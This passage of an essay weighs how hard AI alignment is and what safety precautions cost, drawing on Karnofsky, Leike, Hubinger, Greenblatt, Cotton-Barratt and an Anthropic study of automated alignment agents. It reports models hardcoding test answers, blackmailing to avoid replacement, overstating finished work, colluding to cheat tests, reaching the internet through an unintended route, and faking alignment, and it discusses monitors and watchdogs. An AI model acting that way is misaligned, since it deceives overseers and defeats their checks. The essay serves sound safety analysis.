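A pessimist can answer that success is also a specific event. If most ways of building a very capable AI end badly, not knowing what will happen is a reason to expect failure. Neither success nor failure is obviously the right default assumption, so the useful part of Karnofsky's argument is his description of how a project with few precautions could succeed. He had in mind precautions close to the customary minimum, though he thought companies might add more for business reasons, such as avoiding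 lawsuits.

### When human-level AI might be easy to align

Karnofsky starts with an AI roughly as capable as a person. Its developer first trains it to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then uses reinforcement learning, with people judging the results. He thought danger was likely by default but that several things could make alignment easy.

One is accurate rewards. Suppose a chemist trains the enzyme-designing AI by rewarding designs that look promising. If she tests every design in the laboratory, the AI can do well only by designing good enzymes, but if she just reads its summaries, it may learn to write persuasive summaries instead.

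Pretraining might also make the right lesson easy to learn. Rewarding an AI for pleasing its supervisor could teach it to do what the supervisor hopes for, but could also teach it to fool the supervisor into thinking it did. An AI that has read a vast amount of human writing may already have the ordinary human concept of doing what someone hopes for, so a little reinforcement learning could be enough to steer it towards doing that. Fooling the supervisor is harder, and regular audits could make it a losing strategy for an AI with only human-level ability.

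Karnofsky also thought it safer for people to approve each step of a task than to judge only the result, because long stretches of unsupervised work leave more room for deception. For him, the remaining open question was whether capable AIs tend to develop ambitious goals of their own. He saw no clear reason to think that modern training produces an AI that pushes a single goal as far as it can.

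### Watchdogs, red-teaming and internal states

If training went slightly wrong, Karnofsky hoped that fairly simple countermeasures would correct it. He proposed three that required luck but no new breakthrough.

Developers could train AI watchdogs to argue that other AIs are dangerous and suggest ways to make them safer. People would investigate a random sample of the accusations in depth. Developers would then train the watchdogs by rewarding important, correct accusations and penalising spurious ones. A human-level AI might be very good at finding flaws in a similar AI.

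Intense red-teaming means searching for situations in which the AI behaves badly, then training it to behave well in them. Developers can't produce every situation they worry about, such as a real chance to take over a government's computers. But they might be able to simulate what would happen inside the AI's neural network if it had such a chance, and train it to behave well in that simulation.

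Developers could also train the AI on its internal states, for example by penalising patterns in the network associated with dishonesty. The AI might learn to disguise the patterns instead of becoming honest. Karnofsky answered that disguising them might be too difficult for an AI of roughly human ability.

The watchdogs depend on people being able to check their accusations. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, described how this could fail. A watchdog might report a conspiracy among other AIs, but the people who investigate find nothing because the scheme is too hard for them to understand. They then can't train the watchdog well, since they don't know which of its reports to reward. Watchdogs are therefore much more promising for the human-level AI that Karnofsky starts with than for AI well beyond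 that level.

### From human-level AI to stronger AI

Aligning the first human-level AI wouldn't end the danger, because somebody could still build a stronger or more careless one. Karnofsky hoped that if alignment was cheap, aligned AIs would greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and that people could use their help to keep it that way. He described three ways this could happen:

- Researchers find a cheap method of alignment that keeps working as AI improves, and most developers adopt it.
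- Somebody demonstrates the danger so clearly that governments enforce safety standards and monitor AI development.
- Something else changes the situation decisively. For instance, AIs become so good at finding and repairing security flaws that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

Safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with capabilities research forever, since one decisive result could be enough. But the same AI labour would also speed up capabilities research, and Karnofsky didn't claim to know which effect would matter more.

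This part of the argument assumes much of what Yudkowsky disputes. Aligned AIs would outnumber the others only if aligning them took little extra time and money. If a careful project takes 50% longer, the first human-level AIs may come from careless projects, and the careful projects would have to catch up.

Karnofsky replied to three objections, each of which he thought was less than 50% likely to be right. The first is that AI could become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has an aligned human-level AI to help. He expected very rapid progress, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and something much stronger, but thought AIs could do a lot of safety work in those months. Progress would also be easier to manage if it mostly produced more AIs of the same ability rather than more capable ones, though he thought more capable ones were the more likely result.

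Another objection is that even human-level ability may require ambitious goals, and that these would probably be the wrong ones. Nate Soares of MIRI argued for this view in a long exchange with Karnofsky. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident in it after more thought, which would still leave a substantial chance that Soares was wrong. The last objection is that attacking may be so much easier than defending that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. Karnofsky answered that people have wanted to cause mass destruction throughout history and haven't managed anything like this.

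Three objections can together make a strong case even if each is less than 50% likely to be right. If each independently had a 49% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 13%, barely above Karnofsky's 10%. At 30% each, it would be 34%. The objections probably overlap, which raises the chance that all of them are wrong, and a correct objection might make success harder without ruling it out. Karnofsky's replies therefore support his claim, but not the stronger claim that minimal precautions will probably work.

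He also pointed out that most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look messy up close. A mosquito net with holes can still prevent malaria. The smallpox example has the same weakness as the Roman bridges, since he chose it from efforts that succeeded. The net is a good comparison for accidents, but a weaker one for an AI that searches for a way around its restrictions, because such an AI might need only one hole.

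### What has changed since 2023

When Karnofsky wrote, developers made the most capable models with a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. He thought this was fortunate because it gave models human concepts and few chances to learn that deception works. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, guessed that reinforcement learning had grown from a negligible share of the computing used for a model to nearly half.

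On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described one effect of this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, often cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. Training had presumably rewarded this narrow trick. Some later models seem to have learned a more general habit of seeking a high score from whoever or whatever is grading them. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but this may teach a model to avoid detection rather than to be honest.

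Patel objected that punishing children for stealing biscuits usually teaches them not to steal. Greenblatt answered that evolution gave children social instincts and that AIs get far more training aimed purely at results. Patel pointed out that AIs also get far more moral training than any child. Neither comparison shows which kind of training has more influence. Developers can also copy an AI a million times and test the copies in strange situations, which nobody can do with a child. Greenblatt accepted that developers might make AIs thoroughly honest.

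Karnofsky's point about pretraining has held up better. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that pretraining gives a model a fairly natural understanding of human values. A model that understands what people want won't necessarily try to do it, but developers no longer have to explain human values from scratch.

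### Leike's evidence that alignment is solvable

The growth of reinforcement learning also tested whether developers could correct the problems it caused. Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and now leads its Alignment Science team, argued in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that they had largely succeeded. He thinks alignment is still unsolved but increasingly looks solvable.

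Leike was worried in early 2025 because some of the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests or lied, and most would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He wrote a memo to his colleagues about it, which he later said hadn't aged well.

His main evidence comes from automated auditing. Researchers give an AI auditor a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace or an AI that will soon be shut down unless it harms people. The auditor tries to make the tested model misbehave, and another AI judges the conversation. According to these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a similar level.

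Simple measures produced much of this improvement. To prevent behaviour such as blackmail, Leike's colleagues added a small set of examples of good behaviour, some reinforcement learning tasks, and synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. This supports Karnofsky's hope that fixes would take little work.

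Models might seem to have improved because they have learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic estimated the size of this effect by looking inside the models, and found that one set of training data made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested. After the data was removed, the model noticed less often and behaved better. If it had been behaving well mostly because it knew it was being tested, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike concluded that awareness of tests explained only a small part of the progress, at least at Anthropic.

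The evidence is good for the behaviours the audits cover, but Leike was assessing his own company's work. He called the audits "very imperfect", although he knew of no better measure. Within months, Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems in situations its tests hadn't covered.

Other problems appear in everyday use. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt complained that AIs exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He saw this mostly on larger, harder tasks. An AI could pass every blackmail test and still do this, since the audits Leike describes look for more dramatic misbehaviour.

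Greenblatt expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious, and he thinks this is roughly what has happened, but a recent increase in several kinds of misbehaviour surprised him. Patel asked how anyone could disprove a theory in which better test results are a bad sign. Greenblatt replied that better results are still reassuring and that worsening results would worry him more. But people have to work out what caused the improvement before relying on it.

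Leike still expects many current methods to work less well once people can't understand what models do. He thinks developers are doing alignment "on easy mode" for now. His team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise work with no clear right answer and made little progress. He hopes developers can avoid facing the hardest version of the problem directly by first building an AI they trust to do alignment research.

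### Hubinger's hard problems

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts most of Leike's good news. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, he calls current models "pretty well aligned". He is still worried because most of the difficulties he expected have not appeared yet.

Hubinger uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, which compares the difficulty of alignment to that of building a steam engine, running the Apollo Moon programme or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can see, alignment is no harder than building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks success in fixing visible faults is weak evidence about whether the real problem is closer to Apollo.

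One difficulty, which Leike also expects, is supervising an AI whose work is too complicated for people to judge. Current models sometimes produce very long records, but people can still understand them with help.

The other difficulty is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways this could go catastrophically wrong and estimated the chance of each.

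| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned AI | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned personality | 10–15% | Developers have met only the easy version |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces an AI with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Developers have hardly met this yet, and it is still the most concerning |

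If the three risks are independent, his 2024 estimates give a 32–43% chance of at least one catastrophe. With his new figure for pretraining and the other two unchanged, the chance is still 29–39%. Most of the reassuring evidence concerns the risk he had always considered smallest.

The misaligned personalities that developers have found so far are easy to recognise. Models with these personalities write down their plans and do melodramatic things such as blackmail, probably because they were trained on a lot of fiction about evil AIs. Hubinger expects this to change as models improve. A weak model that tries to imitate a real superintelligence will do it badly, so training will favour other behaviour. A much more capable model might do it well, and training could then favour the imitation. If the imitated superintelligence was misaligned, the model might also be good at hiding its own misalignment.

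Training on long tasks worries him more. Suppose a company trains an AI to run a business and rewards it for profits over several years. Gathering money and influence helps with almost any such task, so training would encourage it. An AI that came to pursue long-term goals of its own would have a reason to pretend to be aligned, because its developer would otherwise change those goals. Once the pretense worked, training based only on results would not tend to correct its goals.

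The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether this will happen. The agents took extreme measures to complete a task, but investigators found little sign of goals beyond it. This is consistent with Hubinger's view that the most serious problem lies ahead, but also with that problem never arising. Hubinger explains why success with current models is weak evidence about later ones, but he gives much less reason to think that later ones will fail.

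### Barak on rising stakes

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who researches AI safety, agrees that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. But he thinks alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the greater harm that more capable models could do. Models still lie, exploit flaws in how developers score them, and give in to determined attackers. They are far from reliable enough for high-stakes work.

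More reliable AI can still do more harm. Suppose a company's AI makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $10,000. A year later it makes half as many mistakes per task, but the company uses it for ten times as many tasks, and each mistake costs $50,000. The expected loss is then 25 times higher, even though customers would correctly notice that the AI had improved.

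Barak does see one very good sign. Alignment has kept improving even though many models now do work that people can't reliably supervise on a large scale. Developers can use models to monitor other models because they have seen no very significant scheming or collusion between them. He wrote this in March 2026, about four months before OpenAI discovered that its agents had been leaving one another messages and working together to cheat on a test. Cheating together isn't the same as protecting one another from a monitor, but it makes the sign less clear.

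He expects progress on alignment to come from many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and he doesn't think current models are aligned well enough for people to leave the problem to them. If he is right, a project could fall short just by putting its AI to more dangerous uses before it had done enough rounds, even if it hadn't missed any profound insight.

### The logistic success curve

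Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both think that precautions help, but they disagree about how much a modest precaution is worth. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that good advice multiplies a project's odds, which are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Under this rule, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top.

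If a project's chance of success is *p* and a precaution multiplies its odds by *k*, the new chance is

*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

A fivefold improvement therefore raises 15% to 47% (0.75 divided by 1.60), but its effect is very different at other points on the curve.

| Chance of success before | After multiplying the odds by five | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 200,000 | 0.0004 |
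| 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 10% | 36% | 26 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

A fivefold improvement adds the most percentage points when the project starts with about a 31% chance of success. It adds few when that chance is already high, although at 90% it still cuts the chance of failure by more than three-quarters.

A smaller precaution that raises the odds of success by a fifth takes a project from a 15% chance to 17.5%. If their effects multiply, nine such precautions would raise the chance to about 48%, slightly more than a single precaution that raises the odds fivefold. If all nine guard against the same failures, the later ones will add very little.

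A project that starts at a million to one against must improve its odds fivefold eight times to exceed the 25% chance in the 2017 proposition, so Coral gives up on the drone company. For a project with a 15% chance, she says it could make sense to look for ways of reaching 30% or 80%. Reaching 30% means multiplying the odds by about 2.4, and reaching 80% means multiplying them by about 23.

Coral's million-to-one odds are for an imaginary drone company and aren't Yudkowsky's estimate for AI. But he has said that no existing AI project is adequate, and his list of requirements suggests that a project missing several of them is near the bottom of the curve. Karnofsky explicitly denied that people are stuck there. He thought it plausible that developers would do well with almost no special effort, and also plausible that they would fail despite doing everything that could reasonably be expected.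 Between those extremes, ordinary improvements to research, security or monitoring could decide the result.

Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Garriga-Alonso have different starting points mainly because they disagree about what happens when builders overlook something. Yudkowsky thinks success requires many things to go right on the first serious attempt, so one missing requirement can make the others almost worthless. Karnofsky expects imperfect measures to compensate for one another, at least while AI is near human level. Garriga-Alonso goes further and says that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that progress is smooth, and that a new model is too expensive and improves too slowly during training to give anyone a sudden, decisive advantage.

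Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a version of this strategy. Developers would try to catch and correct misalignment in early advanced AI even if they couldn't align it reliably at first, much as bumpers keep a child's badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay treats building and testing these safeguards as a top priority, so the strategy needs less theoretical understanding than Yudkowsky's but still quite a lot of work.

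Someone who is unsure of a project's initial odds of success should still take modest precautions seriously. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that the odds against a project are a million to one, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its probability of success is 15%. Improving the odds fivefold would then raise the average probability of success by about 3.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 15% case. A pessimist who isn't certain therefore can't dismiss the precautions as worthless, but could argue that the same effort might do more good elsewhere, for example in delaying every project.

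### How much does effort reduce the risk?

Greenblatt's estimates suggest that more safety effort would reduce risk substantially. "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try," he wrote. In August 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at about 35 or 40%. Transformer reports that he thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the political will to coordinate and the world invested heavily in safety.

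In the curve's terms, cutting the risk from 35–40% to 7% multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by about seven to nine. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe slightly different events. His overall estimate also includes some chance that governments and companies will try hard, so presumably the risk with little effort is higher than 40% and the benefit of trying hard is larger.

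Greenblatt's account of the work required doesn't fully support either side. He finds it plausible that fairly mundane work would be enough: fixing problems as they appear, checking that the fixes address the cause, and giving outsiders enough information to confirm it. If so, Yudkowsky is wrong about how much new understanding a project needs. But Greenblatt also expects this work to be expensive and to slow companies down, and he fears that they will skip it because they are in a hurry.

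Christiano's conversations with Karnofsky influenced the 2023 argument. In *Returning to ARC*, his summer 2026 post about rejoining the Alignment Research Center, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even if they don't, a project isn't necessarily safe, because developers could apply a working method badly. Partly for this reason, he also puts the overall risk of takeover at about 20–30%.

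Christiano also thinks his organisation's research might reduce the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. This multiplies the odds of avoiding a takeover by only about 1.03, yet he considers it an exceptional opportunity. His judgement makes sense if the world is near the middle of the curve, but if the odds were a million to one against avoiding a takeover, the same research would add almost nothing to the chance of success.

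All of these figures are personal judgements, and the people who give them often influence one another. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Such a large revision by one person shows how little the evidence constrains the numbers. His change of view is still notable, because he had been very worried and came to think existing methods would probably prevent extinction.

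### A chance of success and a reason to rely on it

Karnofsky's conclusion is compatible with Yudkowsky's proposition. The proposition requires a 25% chance of success, so a project with a 10% chance would have to triple its odds. Karnofsky didn't try to answer whether that would take two extra years. His figure is also for the whole world's chance of avoiding a takeover, and a particular careful project could fail while the world got lucky in some other way.

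A person can also think minimal precautions will probably work and still refuse to rely on them. Dalrymple's lowest figure for the chance of human extinction is one in twenty. No airline would fly an aircraft with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing, even though the flight would probably be fine. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to levels people accept from nuclear reactors.

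Relying on a system requires an argument that it will work, not just the lack of an argument that it will fail. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work. Both could be right, because catastrophic misalignment can be unlikely even if nobody can show that the plans will work.

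This difference affects how much time a careful project needs. Even if ordinary feedback training would be enough for the enzyme-designing AI, the project must spend time finding that out before relying on it.

Hubinger expects this to be difficult once people can no longer judge a model's behaviour directly. Developers would then need confidence in a training method before using it, and he thinks the best evidence would come from testing it on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. If the method corrected those models, developers would have some reason to trust it on the real one. Building and testing these models would take time, and the corner-cutting project could skip this work and end up with an equally safe AI.

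## When, and on which tasks, must the cost of safety be paid?

A careful project might take 50% longer because it works more slowly throughout, or because it keeps pace with its rivals for years and then has to pause. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes such differences by letting the safety tax vary with a technology's capability. A curve shows how much safety work people must have done to avert the danger at each level of capability.

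### One-off and permanent costs

Cotton-Barratt measures safety work and capability work in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, and the tax is the first divided by the second. If a project has put 1,000 researcher-months into capability and needs 100 for safety, the tax is 10%.

Some safety problems have a solution that people find once and then keep applying. Once builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings than they had first planned. For such problems, the safety work needed grows until someone finds the solution, then levels off. After that, safety work shrinks relative to capability work, which keeps growing.

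Computer security work never ends, because new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in, so the total work required keeps growing. The safety tax rises if safety work has to grow faster than capability work, and falls if it can grow more slowly.

Most problems require both one-time work and a lasting overhead. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of signals losing information in transit, but they make every transmission slightly less efficient. Alignment could also require both, with one discovery that takes a great deal of work followed by a small, permanent overhead for monitoring.

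Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the ongoing work of applying known measures, because researchers have nothing important left to discover. In between, people have to do the research as well as apply the measures. There could be several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work early.

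He guesses that the height of the safety tax's peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to do the extra work, followed by how suddenly the tax rises. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy, whereas spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. After a large jump in capability, nearly all additional work might have to go into safety for a while, and no organisation can train hundreds of safety researchers overnight. A short peak is easier than a long one because people will put up with more if they know it will end. The final level matters because competition will eventually push people to drop any safety work they can avoid.

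A single curve is a simplification, since safety is a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt also imagines a set of curves, one for each level of risk. Yudkowsky's careful project, which needs only a one-in-four chance of success, is on a low curve, and one that needed a 90% chance would be on a higher one. When people understand a technology well, the curves are usually close together. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a project could accept a 20% tax without knowing whether the extra work made success nearly certain or barely helped.

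### Two projects with the same average cost

An example with invented figures shows why the peak matters. Two projects each have 100 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers. Both have five stages, and each stage needs 100 researcher-years of capability work, which takes the capability team a year. Neither project starts a new stage until its safety team has finished the current one.

| Stage | Safety work in the steady project (researcher-years) | Safety work in the peaked project (researcher-years) |
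|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Average tax | 20% | 20% |
| Highest tax in any stage | 20% | 80% |

The steady project takes five years, as long as a corner-cutting project with the same capability team. It pays for 20 extra people but loses no time. In the peaked project, the safety team has little to do for two years and then needs four years for the third stage, so the project takes eight years. This three-year delay is longer than the two years that Yudkowsky's proposition requires.

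The peaked project could reduce the delay by starting its safety work early. If its safety researchers used their spare time in the first two stages to prepare for the third, they would finish 30 researcher-years of work in advance, and the project would take six and a half years. If everyone could also switch freely between capability and safety work, it would take five years. But Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may be impossible until AI reaches a certain level of capability, and that people may need time to think things through. Researchers have measured low overheads for most current safeguards, but those measurements come from the early stages, so we can't use them to determine how high a later peak would be.

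Cotton-Barratt counts all the work up to each point, which would make the peaked project's highest tax 30%. This cumulative figure can look manageable even while the project is stuck in its third stage.

### What happens when AI does the research

Cotton-Barratt thinks the curve for AI is unusually changeable, because particular advances could alter the tradeoff between capability and safety. He expects the curve to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then, AI systems would presumably be doing much of the research.

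Since the tax is a ratio, the effect of automation depends on which kind of research it speeds up. Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes 100 researcher-years of capability work and 20 of safety work, a tax of 20%. If AI makes capability researchers five times as productive but doesn't help safety researchers, the tax rises to 100%. If only safety researchers get the fivefold speedup, the tax falls to 4%, and if both groups get it, the tax stays at 20%.

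Whether Yudkowsky's proposition is true can also depend on automation. If a corner-cutting project takes 24 months and a careful one needs another 6 months of safety work at the end, the delay is 25% and the proposition is false. If AI then cuts the capability work to 6 months but the safety work still takes 6 months, the delay is 100% and the proposition is true.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, strongly emphasizes the order in which AI learns to do things. Even a small speed-up could be crucial if it lets a tool for reducing risk arrive before the capability that creates the risk. Automating alignment research might turn a task that people couldn't finish in time into one that mainly needs enough computing power.

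The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can trust to make the next AI safer, to estimate its risks better, or to restrain development when necessary. He thinks that if only the first loop benefits from AI labour, people will probably soon have systems they can't control, unless they restrain development for a long time.

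Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help enormously with safety but can't yet overpower humanity. If people can slow down only for a limited time, he would have them do it then. An earlier pause would mostly give human researchers more time, and a later one would involve working with much more dangerous systems. However, he admits that early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practised. He also understands why people distrust a plan to rush towards dangerous AI and slow down only at the last moment.

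Some people doubt that the sweet spot exists. Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to think that AI labour will stay unsafe or unhelpful until alignment has made radical progress, and that humans would need enhanced abilities to make that progress. If they are right, humans will have to do the most demanding part of the safety work themselves, while AI could still be speeding up careless rivals.

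### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, presents evidence that AI can already do some of this work. AI agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results before trying again.

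Three to five public tests measured each fault. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score averaged these shares in a way that gave zero if the method failed to improve on any one test. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also held back one test and didn't tell the agents which it was.

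According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults, and these improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on a proposal. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

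The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents could learn from roughly 150 attempts and report the best. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and a researcher costs $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs $960, less than the $1,200 for a proposal that takes one researcher eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of the chips used for training and of the people who built and checked the tests.

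The fixes also lowered performance. An appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows lower scores for following instructions on all ten faults, with losses of between 9.5 and 12 percentage points on five of them. Anthropic's announcement, however, says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The study rejected a method only if the loss was clearly larger than chance, which usually took a drop of 11 to 13 points because there were so few test questions.

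In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap on audits of the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This experiment is the closest in the study to a careful project's real work, because the AI was aligning a stronger successor. But Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training, and Opus 4.8's full training covers many things these audits didn't measure.

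A project that already knows what is wrong with its AI, and has good tests for the fault, can therefore expect to spend much less time correcting it than a few years ago. A corner-cutting project could use the same agents to correct faults its customers notice, so the gap between the two projects would shrink by less than the time saved.

### Slow experiments and hidden errors

The study provides much less evidence about faults that nobody has found. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent needs a test to aim at, and that some faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now produce their most capable models.

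Harder faults may also take longer to observe. If each attempt takes 30 minutes and five run at a time, 150 attempts need about 15 hours of training. If each attempt had to run for three days because the fault appeared only during long tasks, the same search would take 90 days. More chips would help only partly, because the agents learn from earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would raise the tax as AI took on longer and more important work.

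Other alignment research can't be scored at all. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which even experts may disagree. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely release an AI to see whether it causes a disaster. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, and must judge how much the results prove.

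Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could do this badly without intending to deceive anyone. An agent trained on people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. It may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents built from the same model may miss the same errors, so a hundred agreeing studies could provide little more evidence than one, and someone who combined them into a single verdict could be very confident in a wrong conclusion.

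Chen and colleagues avoided most, but not all, of this problem by choosing faults with fixed tests. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and both conducted and judged the audits, so a blind spot they share could have gone unnoticed at every stage. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. Eight tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

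If a careful project must have people check all fuzzy research, automation will speed up its capability work more than its safety work. If it skips the checks, it may finish sooner with an unreliable verdict.

### Expensive safety for a few tasks

Costs can also differ between tasks at the same moment. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) says he thinks a company could get most of the benefit of safety measures that use a lot of computing by reserving very expensive, very reliable AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. The usual objection to such measures is that a company paying for them will lose to one that doesn't, but Gooen argues that this assumes the company uses them on every task.

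As with the extra labour for verified software, the rise in total cost depends on how much of the work needs to meet the higher standard. If 1% of the work costs twenty times as much and the rest costs the same as before, the total rises by 19%.

| Share of work given expensive treatment | Cost multiplier | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |
| 1% | 20 | 19% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% |
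| 5% | 20 | 95% |
| 10% | 20 | 190% |

The first row is Gooen's own example, whose total he rounds to 10%. With a multiplier of 20, the total stays below 50% as long as the share the multiplier applies to is under about 2.6%.

The share of risky tasks has to be measured by their cost, not their number. If the riskiest 1% of tasks are each ten times as long as the others, they make up about 9% of the ordinary cost, and doing them safely at twenty times their ordinary cost raises the total by 174%. This could happen, because training a new model is one of the riskiest and largest things an AI company does.

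A small increase in work can also cause a long delay. Suppose a project has 1,000 one-day tasks and can do 20 at a time, so it takes 50 days. Ten of the tasks are risky, and each can start only when the one before it is finished. If safety makes each of these take 20 days, together they take 200 days, so the project takes four times as long although its total work rose by only 19%. If the extra work instead goes into 20 checks that run at once, there may be hardly any delay.

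### Which tasks are the risky ones?

A project can concentrate its safety spending on risky tasks only if it can tell which tasks those are. Gooen thinks some cases are obvious, such as developing a frontier model or moving a large company's database. If a company sold a more reliable agent at a hundred times the price, he expects customers would choose it for some of their most important work. They probably would if their own money were at risk, but they have less reason to pay to protect everyone else.

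Safety costs more when risky tasks are hard to tell from harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 of a project's million tasks are risky, and that its filter catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The project then sends 59,000 tasks for expensive treatment, which raises total cost by 112%, compared with 19% if the filter flagged only the risky tasks and caught them all. The filter also misses 500 risky tasks. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5% would lower the cost increase to 27%, but the filter would still miss those 500 tasks.

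Gooen's other answer is to arrange the work so that ordinary agents can't do anything very dangerous. Companies give only a few trusted people access to the bank account, and other employees send them requests. An AI project could likewise let only its most reliable agents change the training code or use the internet. It would then have to identify dangerous permissions instead of dangerous tasks. This seems more practical, although in 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a supporting service that wasn't meant to give them access.

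Recognising that a task is risky isn't enough either. OpenAI hardly needed a filter to recognise that a test of hacking ability was dangerous, but it ran the test without the monitors it already used elsewhere.

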